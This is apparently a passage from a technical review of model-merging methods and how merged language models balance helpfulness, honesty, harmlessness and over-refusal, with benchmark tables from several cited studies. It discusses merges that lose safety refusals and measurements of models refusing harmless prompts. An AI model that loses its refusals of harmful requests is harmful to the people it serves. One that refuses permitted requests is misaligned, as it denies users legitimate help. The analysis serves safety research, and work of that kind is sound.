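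The helpfulness score averages eight tests, seven of them on maths, general knowledge or programming. The eighth, MT-Bench, grades open-ended conversation from 1 to 10, while the others run from 0 to 100. The average includes all eight without rescaling, so one point on MT-Bench raises the helpfulness score by only 0.125. A chatbot could become much more willing to help with this score barely changing. The honesty score is the share of 500 responses in which GPT-4 finds no hallucination.

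### Merging with singular vectors

TSVM was the best of the twelve existing methods on both base models. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Task Singular Vectors*. They object that task arithmetic treats a network as one long list of numbers, although a layer's weights usually form a matrix. TSVM works on each layer's matrix separately.

Singular value decomposition splits an expert's change to a layer, Δ, into a sum of simple parts:

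Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with a strength given by the singular value s. A few parts usually account for most of the change. *Task Singular Vectors* reports that compressing the changes to 10% of their original size retained 99% of accuracy.

*Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026), a study of speech recognition, describes the merging method. With T experts, the method keeps only the strongest parts of each expert's change from the base model, for example a fraction 1/T. It puts the input patterns of all the experts side by side and replaces them with the closest set of mutually perpendicular patterns, then does the same for the output patterns. It then rebuilds the combined change using the original strengths, scales it and adds it to the base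 model.

Making the patterns perpendicular reduces interference, because an input that exactly matches one expert's pattern no longer triggers a response from the others. But TSVM keeps the original singular values, so an expert with a larger task vector still contributes a larger change.

### Does RESM restrain large updates?

RESM adds two steps to TSVM. The first gives each expert a weight in each layer. For every row of the expert's task matrix, Yang and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the absolute changes, and keep only changes larger than μ + 3σ. If oᵢ is the total size of these outliers for expert i, its weight is

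αᵢ = oᵢ / (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ).

RESM multiplies the expert's singular values by this weight. According to Yang and colleagues, experts with larger outliers get less weight, which stops large updates from dominating.

The printed formula does the opposite, giving more weight to the expert with the larger outlier total. If one of two experts has four times the other's total, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first expert's singular values are probably larger too, and if they were four times as large, its contribution would be sixteen times the other's. The weights sum to 1, which keeps each weight from exceeding 1 but doesn't make the contributions equal. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the method's motivation, which treats outliers as noise from inconsistent preference labels, because it uses only the outliers to set the weights.

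The second step decides how many parts of each change to keep. For a layer with d dimensions, RESM keeps

k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω),

rounded down, where Ω is the share of changes smaller than 0.1. The number is supposed to vary between layers. However, if the changes are as small as those Yu and colleagues measured, Ω is close to 1 everywhere, and each expert keeps about 80% of its parts in every layer.

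Five experts would then need four times as many perpendicular directions as the layer has dimensions, which is impossible. If each kept a fifth, they would just fit. Yang and colleagues make the patterns perpendicular before discarding any, because they think discarding first would lose information needed to separate the experts. *Model Merging* (2026) suggests the reverse order, because it found that reducing interference works better after compression.

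The experiments may have used different rules from those printed in the paper. With five experts, the printed weights average 0.2, which would make RESM's change to the model much smaller than TSVM's at the same scaling factor. Yet the two methods scored similarly. On Llama-3, RESM beat TSVM by 0.3 points in helpfulness, 1.0 in harmlessness and 2.0 in honesty (ten answers out of 500). We can't tell from these results whether RESM prevents large updates from dominating.

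### Two tests inside one harmlessness score

The harmlessness score is the average of two percentages. For the first, Yang and colleagues gave each model 1,817 harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench and counted the safe replies. They used a version of MD-Judge, a model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe answers, to classify the replies. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) reports that MD-Judge performed about as well as a GPT-4 judge on two outside benchmarks.

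The second percentage comes from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. To build it, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones. They kept the rewrites that at least two of three other models judged safe, such as "What are some legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered?" They also made a harder subset from prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

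A higher OR-Bench score in Yang and colleagues' results means less over-refusal, although their term "refusal score" might suggest the opposite. They state that higher values are better on every test, and they mark OR-Bench with an upward arrow in an appendix table. This reading also fits independent results from Cui and colleagues, who found that Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard prompts. It therefore answered about 31%, close to the 26.97 that Yang and colleagues give for the same model.

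The table gives the Llama-3 results, with the two percentages shown separately.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench: safe replies | OR-Bench: prompts answered | Harmlessness average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | 59.07 |
| Helpful expert | 59.64 | 55.00 | 89.83 | 42.06 | 65.95 |
| Honest expert | 58.98 | 54.67 | 92.18 | 21.95 | 57.07 |
| Harmless expert | 58.82 | 53.33 | 92.36 | 27.92 | 60.14 |
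| Helpful and honest expert | 59.86 | 56.00 | 90.86 | 39.80 | 65.33 |
| Helpful and harmless expert | 59.34 | 54.50 | 90.27 | 58.86 | 74.57 |
| Hummer data mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 71.11 |
| Plain average | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 66.60 |
| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 78.60 |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 79.60 |

For Hummer, the paper prints a harmlessness average of 73.21, but the mean of its two scores is 71.11.

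TSVM raised the average by 19.5 points, although the merged model was slightly less safe than the base model. It gave about 31 more unsafe replies out of 1,817 and answered about 538 more harmless prompts out of 1,319. Chance might explain the small loss of safety, but not the increase in answers. If over-refusal counts as a failure of helpfulness, helpfulness prevailed in this merge, even though the scores suggest that harmlessness did.

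The single-objective experts show the same problem. The helpful expert gave more unsafe replies than the base model and the harmless expert gave fewer, yet the helpful expert raised the harmlessness average to 65.95 and the harmless expert raised it only to 60.14.

The average is useful because it measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused everything would average about 50, and so would one that complied with everything. The TSVM merge clearly told the two kinds of request apart better than the base model did, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer.

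On Llama-3, the harmlessness average could hardly have reflected safety, because the base model already replied safely to 91% of the harmful prompts. Perfect safety with no other change would have raised the base model's average by 7.5%, while answering every OR-Bench prompt would have raised it by 62%. Of the twelve existing methods, DELLA-TIES, which deletes changes at random according to their size and then applies TIES, had the highest harmlessness average (78.99) but the lowest SALAD-Bench score of any Llama-3 model in the comparison (87.95).

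The result was more extreme in a second experiment, in which Yang and colleagues merged models from three stages of training that each included helpfulness data. The DARE merge raised Llama-3's average harmlessness score by 45%, but the model's share of unsafe replies also rose, from 8.84% to 14.24%.

A model can score higher on one test without scoring lower on the other. On Llama-3, all three data mixtures and seven of the twelve merges raised both scores. DELLA without TIES scored 91.37 on SALAD-Bench and 63.31 on OR-Bench, so it answered almost as many harmless prompts as TSVM and did not become less safe.

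The combined score also affects which objectives appear to conflict. Yang and colleagues say that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Yet honesty training made both base models safer on SALAD-Bench, raising Llama-3's score by 1 point and Mistral's by 6. The harmlessness average fell because the honest experts refused more harmless prompts. Harmlessness training lowered honesty by about 3 points on Mistral but by only 0.17 on Llama-3.

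### How cautious the base model already was

Mistral started out less safe than Llama-3 and far less prone to over-refusal, and there the TSVM merge improved both scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench: safe replies | OR-Bench: prompts answered | Harmlessness average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | 76.38 |
| Helpful expert | 42.48 | 60.60 | 74.84 | 80.67 | 77.76 |
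| Honest expert | 40.58 | 65.20 | 83.98 | 60.82 | 72.40 |
| Harmless expert | 41.90 | 59.00 | 85.43 | 69.54 | 77.49 |
| Helpful and honest expert | 41.18 | 61.33 | 78.74 | 77.23 | 77.99 |
| Helpful and harmless expert | 42.94 | 50.60 | 79.83 | 86.05 | 82.94 |
| TSVM | 43.02 | 61.10 | 83.25 | 78.51 | 80.88 |
| RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 82.25 |

The helpful and harmless experts have nearly the same harmlessness average, although they changed in opposite ways. The helpful expert answered more harmless prompts and gave more unsafe replies, while the harmless expert did the reverse.

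The TSVM merge kept 70% of the harmless expert's gain on SALAD-Bench, (83.25 − 78.07)/(85.43 − 78.07), and 64% of the helpful expert's gain on OR-Bench, (78.51 − 74.68)/(80.67 − 74.68). Neither objective dominates by this measure, though the other three experts also contributed to both results. The same calculation would mean little on Llama-3, where the harmless expert gained only 1.2 points on SALAD-Bench, which could easily be due to chance.

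The two merged models are also more alike than the two base models were. The gap between Llama-3 and Mistral shrank from 47.7 to 10.8 points on OR-Bench, and from 13.1 to 6.2 points on SALAD-Bench. Perhaps training on the preference data moves every model towards the same level of caution. A very cautious model would then become more willing to answer and a less cautious one would become safer, even with the same datasets and merging method. Two base models are too few to establish this, and the gaps may also have shrunk because a model close to 100 on either test has little room to improve.

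Developers can also reduce over-refusal without merging. Cui and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's next version of the model, refused 31.0% of the hard prompts, about the same as the TSVM merge's 32%. They also report that newer Llama models refuse fewer safe prompts but answer more toxic ones.

Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested on OR-Bench, those that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no such relationship. The prompts may explain the difference, because OR-Bench's safe prompts are rewritten versions of harmful ones, and a model that reacts mainly to the topic will refuse both. The Mistral merge avoided the usual trade-off by improving on both tests.

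Mistral's honesty fell slightly, from 62.17 to 61.10. The difference is about five answers out of 500 and could be chance, but honesty also fell in all the other Mistral merges. The most likely source is the expert trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which scored only 50.60. It also answered the most OR-Bench prompts, so it may have attempted more questions that it couldn't answer accurately. On Llama-3, though, the corresponding expert answered far more prompts and became slightly more honest.

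### Equal weights and unequal votes

Merging the five experts with equal weights still weights the three objectives unequally, because three experts learned from helpfulness data but only two from harmlessness data and two from honesty data. Yang and colleagues say that preference datasets generally reward helpfulness to some extent, whatever their main purpose, so every expert may shift the merged model toward helpfulness. The task vectors may also differ in length, because each expert trained for one pass through its own data.

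The model made by plain averaging of the Llama-3 experts scores 91.7 on SALAD-Bench and 41.5 on OR-Bench, close to the experts' mean scores of 91.1 and 38.1. It answers more prompts than the base model mainly because most of the experts do, so the result is not evidence that averaging favours helpfulness.

The sign election in TIES may give the majority a further advantage. Yang and colleagues tested task arithmetic, DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs (which drops both the largest and the smallest changes) with and without TIES. On Mistral, adding TIES to any of the four lowered the SALAD-Bench score by 1.5 to 2.4 points and raised the OR-Bench score by 7 to 11 points. On Llama-3, it lowered the SALAD-Bench score and raised the OR-Bench score for every method except DARE.

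Choudhary and colleagues got the opposite result. Their TIES merge favoured refusal, the objective with the larger weight changes. Here, several experts trained partly on helpfulness may outweigh the harmless one by changing the same parameters in the same direction.

TIES can also make the merged change stronger, but strength alone wouldn't explain the Mistral results. Task arithmetic lowered OR-Bench from 74.68 to 71.04, so a stronger version of the same change should have lowered it further, but TIES raised it to 81.13. Yang and colleagues don't give the merge weights, however, so the methods may differ in other ways. They also don't report a merge of only the helpful and harmless experts, which would give each objective one vote.

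### An earlier merge in six languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had already compared merging with data mixing in a paper with nearly the same title, *Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Diverse Multi-Task Learning*. They trained one copy of the multilingual model Aya 23 8B on safety data and another on general-purpose data, in six languages. They made one such pair with supervised fine-tuning and another with further DPO training, then merged each pair in four ways.

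The table gives separate scores for safety and general quality. "Harm" is the change in harmful responses compared with the base model, so a larger reduction is better. "Wins" is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the base model's on general questions.

| Model | Harm, supervised | Wins, supervised | Harm, DPO | Wins, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General expert | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
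| Safety expert | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | −56.1% | 70.0% | −55.9% | 78.5% |

The general expert reduced harm by about 40% without any safety data. Its training prompts came from UltraFeedback, which Yang and colleagues used for their helpful and honest expert. In their experiments, the data changed SALAD-Bench scores by less than a point on either base model. Aakanksha and colleagues note that their version of Aya 23 had no safety optimisation, so it probably had much more room to improve. The tests and languages also differ, but the comparison fits the idea that the effect of the same data depends on how cautious the base model already is.

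TIES gave opposite results with the two training methods. After supervised fine-tuning, the merged model kept only 17% of the safety expert's advantage over the general expert in harm reduction. After DPO, it kept 89%, but its win rate was lower than either expert's. The DPO safety expert also won more often on general questions than the general expert, so the two objectives conflicted less than one would expect from their names.

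These merges can't show which objective prevails at equal weights, because Aakanksha and colleagues searched for the best merge weights. For every method except the linear merge, they also varied the weights gradually across the model. That difference probably explains why SLERP and linear merging gave such different results, even though the two rules are nearly identical for experts from the same base model.

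The effect also varied by language. In English, the linear merge of the DPO experts reduced harm by 33.4%, less than either the general expert (59.1%) or the safety expert (76.4%). This loss is not visible in the merge's average over all six languages, 48.6%, which lies between the two experts' averages.

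## Merges in which safety is lost

When a developer merges a safe chat model with a model trained for maths or medicine, the result is often less safe than the chat model. Refusal survived much better when Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusal model with a harm-grading model, but a maths or medicine model plays a different role in the merge. It has learned a skill, often without any safety training, whereas a helpful expert learns a preference that sometimes competes with harmlessness.

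### Subject experts without safety training

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged each of two chat models with a publicly available expert model. They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, an expert in science and maths, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, an expert in biology and medicine. They then gave each merged model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to count the safe replies.

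The merge weights were chosen in three ways. A grid search tried many settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on the subject. An evolutionary search repeatedly varied the most promising weights, guided by questions and answers on the subject. The third method added safety examples to the evolutionary search.

| Model | Mistral pair: safe replies | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama pair: safe replies | Llama pair: biology accuracy |
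|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| Subject expert | 64.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES, subject data | 61.6% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES, subject and safety data | 78.1% | 54.2% | 96.0% | 73.6% |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| SLERP, subject data | 71.9% | 52.9% | 86.0% | 74.2% |
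| SLERP, subject and safety data | 77.6% | 54.0% | 90.7% | 74.2% |

All the merges lost some safety, but how much they lost differed a lot between the two pairs. With grid search, the TIES merge of the Mistral pair had a safety score 30% of the way from the expert's to the chat model's. For the Llama pair, the figure was 83%, even though OpenBioLLM was the less safe of the two experts. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair much better than the Llama pair.

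Some merges were less safe than any of their parent models. Hammoud and colleagues also merged Mistral (91.6% safe replies), WizardMath (80.0%) and MAmmoTH (65.0%). When the evolutionary search used only subject data, the TIES merge gave 49.1% safe replies and the DARE-TIES merge 48.3%. Three other merges, whose weights were also chosen with subject data alone, fell below their least safe parent by smaller margins.

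### Whether safe models alone can make an unsafe merge

Hammoud and colleagues claim that merging a set of models that includes a misaligned one can produce a misaligned model. Every merge they tested included either MAmmoTH or OpenBioLLM, which gave unsafe replies to 35% and 52% of the prompts respectively. Choudhary and colleagues cite the claim accurately, but later papers sometimes cite the results for a stronger one. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, write that the merges could be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe", which Hammoud and colleagues did not test.

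If a merge can be 16 points less safe than the least safe model in it, a merge of safe models might also be less safe than all of them, but a separate experiment would have to test that.

### Safety data in the choice of merge weights

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat safety as one more skill when choosing the merge weights. They collect harmful questions, put them to all the models in the pool, and keep one refusal for each question. They also have each expert write and answer questions on its own subject. The search then looks for the merge weights that minimise

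L = L_safety + αL_expert,

where each L measures how poorly the merged model predicts the collected answers, and α = 0.3.

Choosing better weights almost restored the chat model's safety for the Llama pair, with little effect on biology accuracy. For the Mistral pair, the best result was 78.3% safe replies, 13 points below Mistral itself. The benefit of better weights is limited if no combination of these models is both safe and skilled.

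Part of the improvement also came from correcting a weak comparison. Replacing the generated biology questions with real ones raised the TIES merge without safety data from 79.8% to 89.7% safe replies. Adding safety data then gained 6.5 points, compared with 16.2 points with the generated questions. The test has only unsafe prompts, so it can't detect over-refusal.

The best merge weights depend on how much safety counts. Jeong and colleagues used their fitted curves to predict the best merge for an objective that combined four skills and safety. When safety counted as much as each skill, the safety expert received a weight of 0.26 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B. When safety counted half as much, its weight fell to 0.16 on Gemma and to zero on Llama. Although these weights are predictions rather than measurements, they show how a developer who cares mostly about skills could drop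 the safety expert entirely.

### Dilution, and how to avoid it

When safety training happens may explain much of the difference from earlier merges. If the chat model and the subject expert descend from the same pretrained model and only the chat model had safety training, an equal average halves the weight changes from that training, even if the expert's subject has nothing to do with safety. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, both experts descended from an instruction-tuned model, so the average diluted only what each expert had added.

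*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeAlign, which avoids the dilution by applying both models' changes at full strength, using task arithmetic with coefficients of 1. The paper tests it on Llama-3-8B experts in medicine and finance, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the safe model. The table gives average accuracy on each subject and the share of safe replies to 659 red-team prompts.

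| Model | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: safe replies | Finance: accuracy | Finance: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 51.6% | 22.6% | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Chat model | 58.1% | 98.8% | 70.8% | 98.8% |
| Subject expert | 61.4% | 29.7% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| SLERP | 62.2% | 92.3% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 98.3% | 74.1% | 97.9% |

MergeAlign kept 99% of the chat model's safety gain in both medicine and finance, along with nearly all of the medical gain and 93% of the financial gain, so neither objective dominated. The experts gave safe replies to these prompts more often than the pretrained model did, so their training seems to have left safety out rather than worked against it. The results got worse when Thakkar and colleagues reduced the coefficients below 1.

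The similar lengths of the two task vectors may have helped. Thakkar and colleagues report that the merged models were about equally far from the expert and from the chat model. Under MergeAlign, the merged model's distance from the expert equals the length of the chat model's task vector, and its distance from the chat model equals the length of the expert's. The two vectors must therefore have been about equally long, unlike the refusal and grading vectors that Choudhary and colleagues merged.

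MergeAlign failed with maths. Adding the chat vector to a Qwen-2.5 coding expert made it safer with little loss of performance, but adding it to a Qwen-2.5 maths expert made the model both worse at maths and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to changes in the weights. That could account for the lost maths ability, but it doesn't explain why safety fell too.

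A similar study of models that handle images shows that safety can also survive averaging. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained the chat model Llama 2 7B to work with images. They removed unsafe examples from the training data, but harmful replies on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Refusals of safe prompts on XSTest fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so the model also became less overcautious.

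Further safety training of this model cut harmful replies to 0.7% on both text and image tests, but refusals of safe prompts rose to 73.2% and average accuracy on image tasks fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Lee and colleagues then averaged the safety-trained model with a copy trained on conversations about images, giving the safety-trained model 40% of the weight. The merged model was as safe as the safety-trained model and scored 61.7% on image tasks, so its accuracy loss was about 12% of the safety-trained model's.

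Most of that damage came from one image test, on which the safety-trained model scored 2%. A drop that large probably means the model refused the questions or answered in the wrong form, so the score is a poor measure of how well it understood the images. Lee and colleagues chose the 40% share by averaging safety and accuracy, so over-refusal on XSTest didn't affect the choice. When they merged the safety-trained model with a different model, Tulu-2-VL, safety fell.

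A developer who has only one model can use the same idea. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averages a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. This recovers much of the safety lost in fine-tuning while preserving performance on the new task.

### Protecting safety-relevant directions

Other methods try to limit a merge only where safety is at stake. Song and Zheng describe LED-Merging, which uses gradients to find the neurons that matter for safety or for other tasks, then separates conflicting updates. Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which works with directions in weight space. Let δ be the merged model's change from an instruction-tuned model, and Δ_k the change made by expert k. AlignMerge looks for the δ that minimises

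Σ λ_k‖δ − Δ_k‖²_G + λ_align‖P_A δ‖²_F + λ_bud[max(0, A_min − A)]².

The first term keeps the merged model close to the experts. On its own, it gives their ordinary weighted average. The second term penalises movement in the directions that most affect the model's behaviour on safety prompts. The third term applies only if an alignment score A falls below a chosen minimum. This score measures how cleanly the model's internal activity separates safe from unsafe prompts.

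If the experts' average change in one direction is 1, and the first and second terms penalize movement in that direction with weights of 1 and 4, the best change is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In a direction that doesn't matter for safety, the change stays at 1.

Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, a safety-trained version and specialised experts.

| Model | Toxicity rate | Helpfulness |
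|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4% | 76.8 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 75.4 |
| Expert 1 | 25.8% | 81.6 |
| Expert 2 | 24.1% | 82.2 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 81.1 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 80.6 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 81.5 |

The plain average was much closer to the experts on both measures, so here helpfulness prevailed over safety. AlignMerge kept most of the helpfulness and most of the safety. Without its second term, the toxicity rate rose to 14.7%, and without its third, it rose to 13.9%. Averaged over four other model families, the toxicity rate was 23.4% for plain averaging and 8.9% for AlignMerge.

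These results come from a preprint that also compares earlier methods. It credits MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describes it as tuning merge weights on safety data, so its "MergeAlign" results may not be for Thakkar and colleagues' method of that name. The comparison also does not measure over-refusal separately.

### From a pretrained model to its chat version

The clearest test of dilution is to merge a chat model with its own pretrained version, because only the chat model had any safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this with SLERP to make chat models less overconfident, and also checked safety at each merge weight.

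In the table, λ is the chat model's share. ToxiGen is a dataset of hateful and harmless statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Gemma-3-12B: IFEval | Qwen-2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
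| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 20.9 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

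On Gemma, an equal merge kept 49% of the chat model's gain in instruction following but almost none of its gain on ToxiGen. Even at λ = 0.9, the merge lost 65% of the ToxiGen gain. Every Qwen merge scored slightly below the pretrained model.

But ToxiGen may not show what happens to refusals. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of generated toxicity, yet four Gemma models with different merging weights all scored exactly 43.2, which would be odd for free text. If the test instead asked the models to label statements as hateful or not, models that gave every statement the same label would get identical scores. The sudden change between weights of 0.9 and 1 is also suspicious, since instruction following barely changed there. Testing a few weights in that range would show whether the change is real or comes from how the test was run.

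Hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, changed little. This is unsurprising, because a pretrained model already contains most of it. WMDP does not measure whether a model will provide that knowledge when asked.

Hu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model is a "safety floor", and that merging with it adds no new risk because anyone can already download it. The Qwen scores don't quite fit this argument, though the differences are small. A merged model also follows instructions far better than a pretrained one, so it could be more dangerous if its refusals had weakened. In the version published in 2026, Hu and colleagues still advise rigorous safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

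### Gradual or sudden loss

If safety were diluted in proportion to the merge weight, a merged model's score would lie on a straight line between its parents' scores. The table compares that prediction with several results. The first three rows show safe replies to harmful prompts, and the last three show ToxiGen scores.

| Merge | Share of the safe model | Score if proportional | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
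| Lee and colleagues, image models | 0.4 | 57.1 | 99.5 |
| Thakkar and colleagues, medicine (SLERP) | 0.3 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| Thakkar and colleagues, medicine (SLERP) | 0.7 | 78.1 | 88.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, Gemma | 0.5 | 64.8 | 43.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, Gemma | 0.9 | 82.1 | 58.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen | 0.9 | 80.6 | 58.1 |

None of these merges follows the line. Safe replies survived better than a proportional loss would predict, and ToxiGen scores much worse.

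Work on "safety basins" suggests that the loss can be sudden. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term for a region around a safe model's weights in which the model stays safe. It shifts the weights by increasing amounts, either in a random direction or along the line to another model, and measures safety at each point. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as collapsing abruptly once the weights cross the edge of a basin. A merged model could then keep nearly all of its safety over a wide range of merging weights and lose most of it just beyond that range.

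The loss can also be gradual. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that successful attacks declined slowly over a series of steps from a model with weak safety training to one with stronger training. Both models had safety training, however, so the path between them may never have left the safe region.

The effect of merging on safety also depends on how the model picks its words. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that if a model samples its words at random, its rate of unsafe replies changes smoothly with the weights, though possibly very fast. If it always picks the most likely word, a tiny change in the weights can turn a refusal into an answer. Each harmful prompt may then have a merge weight at which the reply flips. The overall refusal rate falls gradually if these merge weights vary widely from prompt to prompt, and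 abruptly if they are close together.

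## Merging short-answer and long-reasoning models

Merges unrelated to safety can also switch suddenly between two behaviours. Some language models answer directly, while others first work through the problem in writing, often for thousands of tokens. Merging one of each is a useful comparison with merging a helpful model and a harmless one. A chatbot needs both behaviours, each on the right prompts, and answer length is much easier to measure than harmfulness.

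### One mode replaces the other

Work on Mixture-Trained Merging (MTM), a method from October 2026, included such a merge using OLMo-7B, a pretrained model. One copy was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 direct answers, and another on 10,000 answers that begin with a block of written reasoning. The two copies were merged linearly, and the result was tested once with prompts that asked for reasoning and once with prompts that asked for a direct answer.

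The merged model used the mode of the expert with the larger merge weight, and its answers were nearly the same length whichever mode the user requested in the prompt. A developer could still change the mode by changing λ.

Share kept could easily miss this failure. If λ favours reasoning, the merged model may match the reasoning expert on every prompt that asks for reasoning and fail only when someone wants a short answer. Over-refusal needs a separate count for the same reason.

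### Do separately trained experts drift apart?

MTM's developers attribute poor merges to incompatible weights. They argue that experts trained on single objectives move far from the starting model in different directions, so the models on the line between two experts lie outside any region of weights that works well for both objectives (a region of good models is called a *loss basin*).

Their other example is a merge of a maths expert and a code expert, both trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from about 85% to below 50% as the code expert's share rose. But the code expert alone scored only 53.9%, with a standard deviation of 11 points over repeated evaluations. Accuracy would therefore fall by about 30 points from one expert to the other even without a bad region in between. The results show a bad region only if merged models score below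 the straight line between the experts' scores.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) uses a measure that allows for unequal experts. If ℓ is the loss and θ_λ the model that lies a share λ of the way from expert A to expert B, the *loss barrier* is

max over λ of [ℓ(θ_λ) − (1−λ)ℓ(θ_A) − λℓ(θ_B)].

This is the furthest the loss rises above the straight line. Kozodoi and colleagues instead subtract the plain average of the two experts' losses from the highest loss on the path. If the experts have losses of 1 and 3, this gives a barrier of 1 even when the loss rises in a straight line.

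Even so, Kozodoi and colleagues found only moderate barriers between their experts. The average barrier grew with longer training, as expected under the drift account, but it stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best training length. By that point, simple averaging had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy. They conclude that the experts were still in the same basin and that noise specific to each one made averaging less accurate. Their experts were LoRA adapters, which limit how the weights can change, so full fine-tuning might produce larger barriers.

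MTM's developers measured accuracy across many mixtures of maths, code and instruction-following experts. Accuracy was high near the relevant expert and dropped steeply towards the middle, which is better evidence for a bad region than the fall on MATH-500. *ReasonAny* (2026) also reports that merging reasoning models with experts in other subjects often damaged both reasoning and subject skills.

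But incompatible weights explain damage to both skills more naturally than they explain the OLMo failure. A model in a bad region should do both things poorly, whereas the merged OLMo model did one thing regardless of the request.

### An abrupt switch between two Qwen models

Other researchers merge short-answer and long-reasoning models on purpose. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the aim as a model that reasons at medium length. In *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), the goal is to shorten the reasoning while preserving reasoning ability, by scaling the reasoning model's task vector separately in each layer.

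Some of this work contradicts the drift account. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that linearly interpolating between a direct model and a reasoning model produces well-behaved models. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) compares these interpolated models to checkpoints saved during the training that turns one into the other.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, tested a series of merges between two released versions of Qwen3-4B, the direct "Instruct" model and the reasoning "Thinking" model. In the table, λ is the Thinking model's share of the merge, and "reasoning" is the share of answers with an explicit reasoning block. AIME'25 is a maths competition, and IFEval tests instruction following.

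| λ | AIME'25: accuracy | AIME'25: tokens | AIME'25: reasoning | IFEval: accuracy | IFEval: tokens | IFEval: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1,174 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 4,933 | 0.0% |
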